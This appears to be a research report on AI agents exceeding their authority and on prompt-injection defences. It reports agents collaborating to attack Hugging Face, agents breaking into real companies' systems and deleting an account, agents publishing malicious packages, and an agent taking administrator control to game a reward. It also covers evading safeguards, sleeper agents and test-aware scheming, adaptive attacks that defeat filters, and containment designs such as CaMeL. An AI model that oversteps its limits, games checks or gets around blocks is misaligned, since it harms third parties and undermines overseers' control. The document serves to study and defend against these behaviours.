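METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 that joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions to the test online, while METR thinks they mainly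 wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their account of the motives is less certain than the scale of the activity.

The agents also developed their own rules, such as allowing an agent to call a "hold" on an action or veto it. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had called a hold. It treated the other agents' silence as permission, though they had no authority to give it.

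OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it reported three incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.
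- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abort. The command didn't work because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside system.

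Training an agent to stop is of little use if the software around it doesn't let it stop.

Impossible tasks were a factor at OpenAI too. The test included 198 tasks (22% of 898) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both companies had also turned off safeguards that their released products use and had told the models to attack something, so the incidents don't show how often an ordinary assistant would exceed its scope. But the behaviour also occurs outside cybersecurity. When Anthropic simulated coding and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, tried in 15% and 0% of runs.

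### What made the models stop

An agent might exceed its scope because it lacks information about the rule, or because it has that information and fails to apply it. To investigate, Anthropic restarted models, including Opus 4.7, from points in the recorded incidents and changed the information available to them.

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system |
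|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model had already recognised that it was. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. In the re-runs, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked directly, it answered that it was authorised 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that the authorisation did not. This result isn't surprising, since the second question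 hints at the right answer, but the model could evidently apply the concept of authorisation and seldom did so unprompted. Such a model may need training to check its authorisation unprompted more than it needs to learn a new rule.

Mythos 5 responded differently. Just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged the possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

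A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked on Mythos 5, but its effect weakened within three turns. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. A rule given at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more may therefore have little effect by the end. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It says that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer, but gives no figures.

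### How training can reward a broken rule

Because reinforcement learning scores the outcome, it teaches an agent to break rules when the agent can't finish a task honestly. Suppose the rejected quarterly report becomes a training task, and only the administrator's password will get the message through. In eight attempts, the assistant tells the user about the problem seven times and uses the password once. The developer's program awards 1 if the report reaches the list and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 0.125.

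| Behaviour | Score for sending the report | Difference from average | Score for respecting the block | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the problem (7 attempts) | 0 | −0.125 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Uses the password (1 attempt) | 1 | +0.875 | 0 | −0.875 |

Under the usual score, training reinforces only the single violation and makes each honest attempt slightly less likely. If all eight attempts had stopped at the block, they would have scored 0, and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. The last two columns show the effect of reversing the score, which a developer can do only after noticing that the task is impossible.

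OpenAI found real cases of this kind in the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI reports that agents probed systems outside the task in this way more often as one of the training runs that produced the model went on. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

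To test the link directly, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to break into other people's systems. It doesn't show that cheating caused the real incidents, because flawed environments make up a smaller part of ordinary training than they did in this experiment. Anthropic found no single root cause for those incidents.

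### What the laboratories changed

Both companies have pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026). They also changed the systems around the models, which would help even if the models' behaviour stayed the same.

| Company | Changes in training | Changes in containment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties; reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour in more tasks; thresholds for intervening in a training run | Narrower network access; stronger isolation; monitors that read the agents' reasoning and alert staff |
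| Anthropic | Repair or removal of faulty environments; more tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate block | A classifier that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox; stronger isolation; rules for outside testers |

Some of this work began before the incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring. It put the flagged environments back into use only after they were repaired. After the July disclosures, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

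OpenAI's technical report describes most of its training changes as work in progress and gives no results for them. Its earlier work on the long-running model that submitted to GitHub doesn't isolate the effect of training either. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it had both improved the model's training and added a monitor that can pause a session, and either change could explain the result. The instructions and software used with a model also matter. In preliminary tests after the attack, using those of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, cut the rate at which a model compromised outside systems by more than 99%, with no change to the model's weights.

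Anthropic's tasks that reward stopping are the closest equivalent to adversarial training for unauthorised actions. The developer takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the agent only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. As with refusals, the developer also needs to balance this training with tasks whose obstacles the agent can overcome by permitted means.

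Anthropic dropped such training from Mythos 5. It had a few early tasks of this type, and trained one version of the model with them and another without. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Its alignment tests found only a small difference between the versions, and employees found the second much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, but now calls removing the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they were a particular cause of the laziness.

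In a later comparison, the researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of these tasks. They measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score was about 5.2 at the midway point, 2.8 after the extra training and 4.1 for the released model. The test had only 12 scenarios and a language model did the scoring, but the difference is large.

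### Learning the rule or recognising the test

A model can score well on scenarios that tempt it to exceed its authority either because it has learned to stay within that authority or because it has learned to recognise such scenarios. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour to recognise the trigger better, without removing the behaviour.

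In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding relevant information from the user, before they acted. Across 26 tests that differed from the training data, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests as tests. Covert action fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

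Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic ran 150 simulations of a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three rates. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic's simulations may therefore make models look more dangerous than they are, because a model that thinks no real people are involved may see no harm in breaking the rules. The o3 and o4-mini tests may make models look safer than they are, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave.

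Training may encourage the second habit. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The excuse fails even when the belief is true, because the colleague hasn't given permission in the simulation either. Developers can reward the same restraint whether or not the environment looks real, so that recognising a test gives the model no reason to act differently.

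Some evidence suggests that varied training improves behavior beyond the tests it resembles. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it could hardly have trained its models to pass a test for it. Yet Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 on its new test and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, compared with 4.5 or more for most earlier models. Anthropic credits better environments and more alignment tasks, but the test is a simulation and the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI turned failures from real internal use into new tests, and reports that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in later use. Results from real use are better evidence than another simulation, but OpenAI published no numbers.

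The evidence for training on reasons is less direct here. The o3 and o4-mini experiment, which used written rules and reasoning, sharply reduced the rate of covert action on unfamiliar tests, but it concerned concealment more than authority. In Wang and colleagues' work on prompt injection, training on explanations that compared possible actions made a model much more resistant than training on correct actions alone. Reasons probably also need to be paired with suitable tasks. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's mostly chat-based alignment training on a smaller model, the model's rate of misconduct as an agent fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

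It is also unclear how long such gains last. In other experiments, Anthropic had Claude devise training methods to correct alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Plaut found that caution mostly survived a second round of training, but that round used preference optimisation and did not reward rule-breaking. An agent that has learned to stop at a block may later train on thousands of new tasks, which may include impossible ones that nobody has noticed.

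## How much security training can provide

Training can make an agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it can't guarantee that the agent never will. An attack success rate is an average over the attacks that somebody has tried, so it can't show that every possible attack would fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) contrasts this with cryptography, where a security claim covers all attackers with a given amount of computing power. Nobody can test every text that a stranger might email to an agent, so developers who rely on training have only these rates to go on. A low rate gives less protection when the attacker can try many times.

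### Small rates and repeated attempts

Suppose each email from a stranger has a 0.1% chance of getting the assistant to forward the user's contracts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 800 emails works is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If training cut each email's chance of success to 0.01%, an attacker who sent 800 emails would have about an 8% chance of at least one success, down from 55%. An attacker who could send 8,000 emails would be back at 55%.

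Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Imagine two agents that both obey 1% of attacks across 100 tasks. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every task, while the second always fails on one task and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker has broken about 63 of the first agent's tasks but still only one of the second's. In general, if *p*ⱼ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on task *j*, and there are *J* tasks, the share of tasks broken within *k* attempts is:

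(1/*J*) Σⱼ [ 1 − (1 − *p*ⱼ)ᵏ ]

For more than one attempt, this matches the simple formula only if every task is equally vulnerable. Otherwise it is lower.

Published results for Anthropic's models show the difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts in a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent worked through a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for two later models. The last column extrapolates from the single-attempt rate, assuming all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

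| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The simple formula is close for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success over many, probably because the easy scenarios fall early and the hard ones remain. Still, more attempts helped the attacker in every case. An agent that stopped 95% of single attacks failed in nearly two-thirds of cases when the attacker had 100 attempts.

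The risk can be worse than the formula predicts for two other reasons. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be more likely to work than the first. Attempts on different people are also correlated, because a product's users usually share the same model. A text that fails on the first inbox will probably fail on the next thousand, but one that works may work on most of them. The average success rate could be the same as for independent attempts, but many users would be harmed at once.

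To interpret such a rate, readers therefore need to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacks adapted. Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give separate rates per attempt and per scenario. VentureBeat describes the per-scenario rate as the share of test environments in which at least one attempt worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that neither rate is the chance that a particular user will suffer a breach. That chance also depends on how often anyone attacks her agent.

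### Defences that failed against determined attackers

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including members of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose the attack most likely to work on each defence and used the results of each attempt to improve the next. Against most of the defences, its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

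None of the types of defence tested reliably stopped attacks. Two defences that only change the prompt had allowed as few as 1% of static attacks on AgentDojo, but an automated search for attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

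MELON, another of the 12, relies on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as the result of an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked. A defence that needs secrecy is fragile because its details may leak or an attacker may guess them.

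People found attacks that the automated search missed. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because only one of them had to succeed in each scenario, but a popular product also faces many attackers.

These results show that determined attackers could break the defences, but they do not measure how often an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and in the tests on filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence scores. They caution against comparing the rates for different defences, because the tests differed.

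They attribute the failure of the trained defences to training on fixed or weak attacks. In image classification, only training that searched for new attacks as the model changed gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Later defences that train on stronger attacks, such as SecPO and PIPETTE, have done better. In their developers' own tests, attacks found by genetic search succeeded at most 10% of the time on agent tasks. But those attacks were automated, and human attackers still sometimes beat the model OpenAI trained on the instruction hierarchy.

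### The latest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in resistance to indirect injection from adversarial training against GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. In internal tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

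The gain was smaller in Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, about a third of the 27.0% against Sol. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference between this test and the internal ones. If attempts were independent, the internal rates would be about 44% and 3% within 15 attempts, still a much larger fall. A more likely explanation is that the internal tests also used GPT-Red, so they resembled the training more closely than outside attacks did.

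The ranking of models can also change with the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, slightly fewer attacks succeeded against two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, than against Sol, according to TechRepublic. But in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published with Opus 5, Sol was the most robust of the three.

Anthropic reports lower attack success rates than OpenAI. Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts was the best result in Anthropic's Gray Swan comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (2.6%). The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, was at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, did about as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But Opus 5's 2.0% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the settings must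 have differed.

Gray Swan also publishes its own tracker of model risks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would work ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models were close behind Google's, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself and controls the conclusions, though it also works with developers. The Astra figure lacks that independence because it comes from a test that Gray Swan and OpenAI ran together.

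The spread in resistance between models matters more to most operators than the best result. A company that chooses an open model to save money or keep its data in-house may get little protection from advances in the most resistant models. Cheaper models can also be less resistant than others from the same developer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, got much better at ignoring planted instructions but remained less resistant than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Operators tend to use budget models for quick, repetitive work, which may include reading a lot of mail from strangers.

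Resistance to injection also doesn't show how a model responds to requests from its own user. In Anthropic's tests of agents that write code and operate computers, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

### The model and its filters

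A product's attack success rate may depend on filters as well as the model. Developers can separate the two effects by running the same tests with the added safeguards turned off. VentureBeat reports results with and without safeguards for Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5.

| Agent | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
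|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0% |

Almost all of Opus 4.8's protection in the browser came from Anthropic's safeguards. An agent built on the model without them would have obeyed nearly a third of those attacks. Opus 5 seems much more robust by itself. The safeguards helped Opus 4.6 far less, perhaps because the attacker had 200 attempts to find a text that got past both the model and the filter.

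Resistance also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but usually failed to resist in the graphical interface. An operator needs the figure for the kind of agent she plans to run.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios tested. If these were a random sample of the attacks that users will meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The sample is not random, because real attackers will look for whatever the test left out. The result is impressive, but a test of this size could not justify the headline's "solved". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even an earlier rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

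Easy tests create a similar problem. The latest OpenAI models get nearly perfect scores on commonly used robustness tests, according to Wallace and colleagues, and OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests from its system cards for that reason. A test that every model passes can't show which model is safer or whether the next one has improved.

### The case for continual training

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. It expects the loop of attack and retraining that it runs for Atlas to make new attacks harder for attackers to find and shorter-lived. The company can see its agent's private reasoning, knows its own defences, and can spend far more on computing than most attackers can. It can also reproduce new techniques from real attacks and train against them.

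Security training helps even though it is imperfect. Most criminals want a profit, and when their success rate falls from 4% to 0.2%, they need about 20 times as many attempts for the same return. Outsiders also learn less from a failure than a researcher does. A stranger who emails an agent to get contracts knows only that they haven't arrived, and each suspicious email gives the developer another chance to notice him.

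Training also covers decisions that are hard to write down as rules. An agent may have permission to email a supplier, but someone still has to judge whether a particular attachment belongs in a reply. A trained model makes that judgement every time, with any tool, and the operator doesn't have to foresee the case. Companies already give staff email accounts without a mathematical guarantee that they will use them securely, and OpenAI hopes that users will eventually trust an agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague.

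Recent progress supports this case. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, released about two months later. But requiring more attempts is a weak barrier where each one takes almost no effort or money, as with email. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. By that standard, a lower attack success rate slows the attacker down without providing security. Both views can be right about the same agent. A rate of 0.2% may be good enough for an assistant that books restaurant tables, but not for one that can move a company's money.

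### The case for limits outside the model

The rival position starts from the fact that a language model reads instructions and data in one stream. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on this in December 2025, *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*, which the Frontier Model Forum cites. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. According to the blog SuperAlign, the NCSC warns that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model.

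One argument is that if a model may always be open to deception, designers should assume that an attacker will sometimes control it and should limit what it can do when that happens. Limits enforced by ordinary software hold however persuasive the planted text is. For example, an attacker can't persuade an assistant to email a file that the software prevents it from opening.

#### Tracking where data came from

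CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to the flow of data through an agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the system and explains how it works. Suppose a user tells the email assistant to send the delivery schedule to the address in the supplier's latest message.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which finds the message, extracts the address, opens the schedule and sends it.
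2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs the address, a second, quarantined model reads the supplier's message and returns it.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Here, the address came from the supplier's message, and only the supplier and the user's colleagues may read the schedule.
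4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the call, the values it uses and their labels, and then allows or denies it.

If an attacker plants an instruction to forward the contracts, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't give the planning model instructions, so the program has no step that forwards the contracts. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning his address instead of the supplier's. Separating the two models wouldn't stop that, but the policy would, because his address isn't on the schedule's list of readers.

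This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording doesn't weaken it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the system also treats the model as a black box, so a company can protect a model even if it can't access the weights or retrain it. Microsoft's FIDES system also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are right, the policies forbid the right things and the interpreter has no exploitable faults. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to verify in advance how information will flow. Someone also has to decide who may read each document, which is a large job in a company with millions of files.

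CaMeL also fits some tasks badly because the planning model has to write its program before the agent reads any untrusted material. The program can contain conditions, such as buying other shoes if the rating is below 4.0, but not steps that nobody foresaw. If the user asks the agent to get a software project running, the steps are in the project's setup file, which is untrusted. The agent either lets the file determine what it does, which weakens the separation, or can't finish the task.

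#### Fewer permissions

Least privilege, an older principle of computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarizes the morning's email needs to read the inbox, but not to open the user's drive or send anything. If it can do neither, a stranger's email can't get it to forward the user's contracts.

Permissions can also vary with the task. The Forum describes controls that grant one-time access to sensitive information, and a "logged out" mode in which a browser agent works without the user's credentials. It calls for more research on permissions that an agent receives when a step requires them and loses immediately afterwards. Temporary access suits occasional tasks better than routine ones, because a user who has an agent update her calendar from her inbox every day doesn't want to approve the same access each morning.

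A simpler rule limits which permissions an agent can combine. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the private data and send it out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is one version of this rule, which the Forum describes as a ban on combining all three, at least for higher-risk uses.

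The email assistant shows what the rule costs, because it ordinarily needs all three.

| What the operator restricts | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from unknown senders | The planted instruction never reaches the agent | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Access to private files and messages | The agent has nothing valuable to send | Replies that draw on earlier mail or documents |
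| Outgoing mail to unapproved addresses | The agent can't send the contracts to the thief | Automatic replies to anyone new |

Each restriction suits some users. A solicitor might accept a short list of approved recipients, while a sales office depends on mail from strangers. Another option is to let the agent draft any reply but require the user to send it, which is somewhat slower but keeps most of the benefit.

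### What external limits miss

Limiting an agent's permissions can't stop it from doing harm with the ones it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where a planted instruction can still lead the agent to send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies can catch this by tracking where the data came from, but neither a sandbox nor a policy on email addresses can check whether a permitted message is true, wise or kind.

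The three-property rule mainly addresses data theft. An agent with no outside communication could still obey a planted instruction to delete the user's files. A list of approved recipients wouldn't have stopped the attack that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, who would be on any such list. It also wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over a trusted colleague's account.

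Data tracking has a gap too, because it can't prevent false summaries. If a user asks for a summary of a message, a model has to read that message, and text planted in it may mislead the model. CaMeL can stop the agent from acting on the false summary in forbidden ways, but the user may still believe it and pay the wrong invoice herself.

Malicious requests are even harder to stop with this approach. A user who wants to defraud forty pensioners is authorized to use the assistant's email tool, so a system that protects the user's data from outsiders has no reason to block the emails. An operator could cap the number of messages or block known victims' addresses, but those rules would catch only crude attempts. The main protections are refusal by the model and monitoring by the developer. Opus 5.5's low refusal rate therefore matters even in a product with excellent limits against injection.

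Limits help more with unauthorised actions. The assistant couldn't have used an administrator's password it couldn't read. But a capable agent may look for a way around a limit, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and limits often contain mistakes. OpenAI tested for such workarounds with Auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model can block a risky command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so it couldn't have trained Astra on it.

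Training affects how well external limits work, because a model that respects a block gives the operator some protection even when the block can be bypassed. The protection is incomplete because restrictions come in many forms, and a model may not respect all of them. When Astra met other barriers in workplace tasks, such as an error message denying access, it looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

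Human approval has similar strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications with no attacker present, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions could lead to mistakes. A policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which was already more careful. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult. The Forum also warns that if people click through confirmation requests, their oversight may be only an illusion.

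### Combining the layers

The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into layers and recommends controls for each, combining training with external limits. One layer is the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tool calls.

| Layer | Examples of controls | Possible effect on the stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Adversarial training; a ranking of instructions by source | The assistant usually ignores the planted instruction |
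| System | Filters; sandboxes; limits on files and network access; CaMeL | A filter may catch the email, and a limit may keep the contracts from leaving |
| Harness | Monitoring and logs; marks on outside text; checks on links | Staff can see what happened, and a planted link can't carry data out |
| Tools | Directories of vetted tools; trials in a sandbox | A compromised tool is less likely to plant an instruction of its own |

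Some of these controls, including training and filters, are probabilistic and fail in ways that are hard to predict, while others, such as a block on network access, are deterministic. The Forum wants deterministic controls outside the model's reasoning because detection remains unreliable, and probabilistic ones alongside them because strict limits alone may leave the agent too restricted to be useful. The harness needs particular attention when an agent has a lasting memory, because a planted instruction that the agent saves from an email can influence its work days later, after the email is gone.

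Multiplying the layers' failure rates can underestimate how many attacks get through. If a model obeyed 1% of attacks and a filter missed 10%, independent failures would let through 0.1%. But an attacker can search for text that defeats both, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past the model and its filters even when a system combined several filters. Adding a second filter may therefore help less than adding a different kind of control, such as a network block, which works the same way whatever the email says.

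Deterministic controls can instead fail through human error. The Forum notes that controls on an agent's connections to outside tools depend on how carefully people implement them. Anthropic's agents broke into real companies' systems after someone left open an internet connection described as closed in the agents' prompt. A correct network block would have prevented those intrusions regardless of the models' training.

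Different people control different layers of defense. A company that deploys an agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can restrict the agent's tools and keep logs. The user decides which accounts to connect, and the possible damage grows with the access this gives the agent. The Forum's brief gives no figures for how much each control adds, so operators can't use it to decide how many are enough. A reasonable division is to use hard limits for harms that a simple rule can describe, such as payments above a certain amount, and to rely on training where the same action may be right or wrong depending on its purpose.
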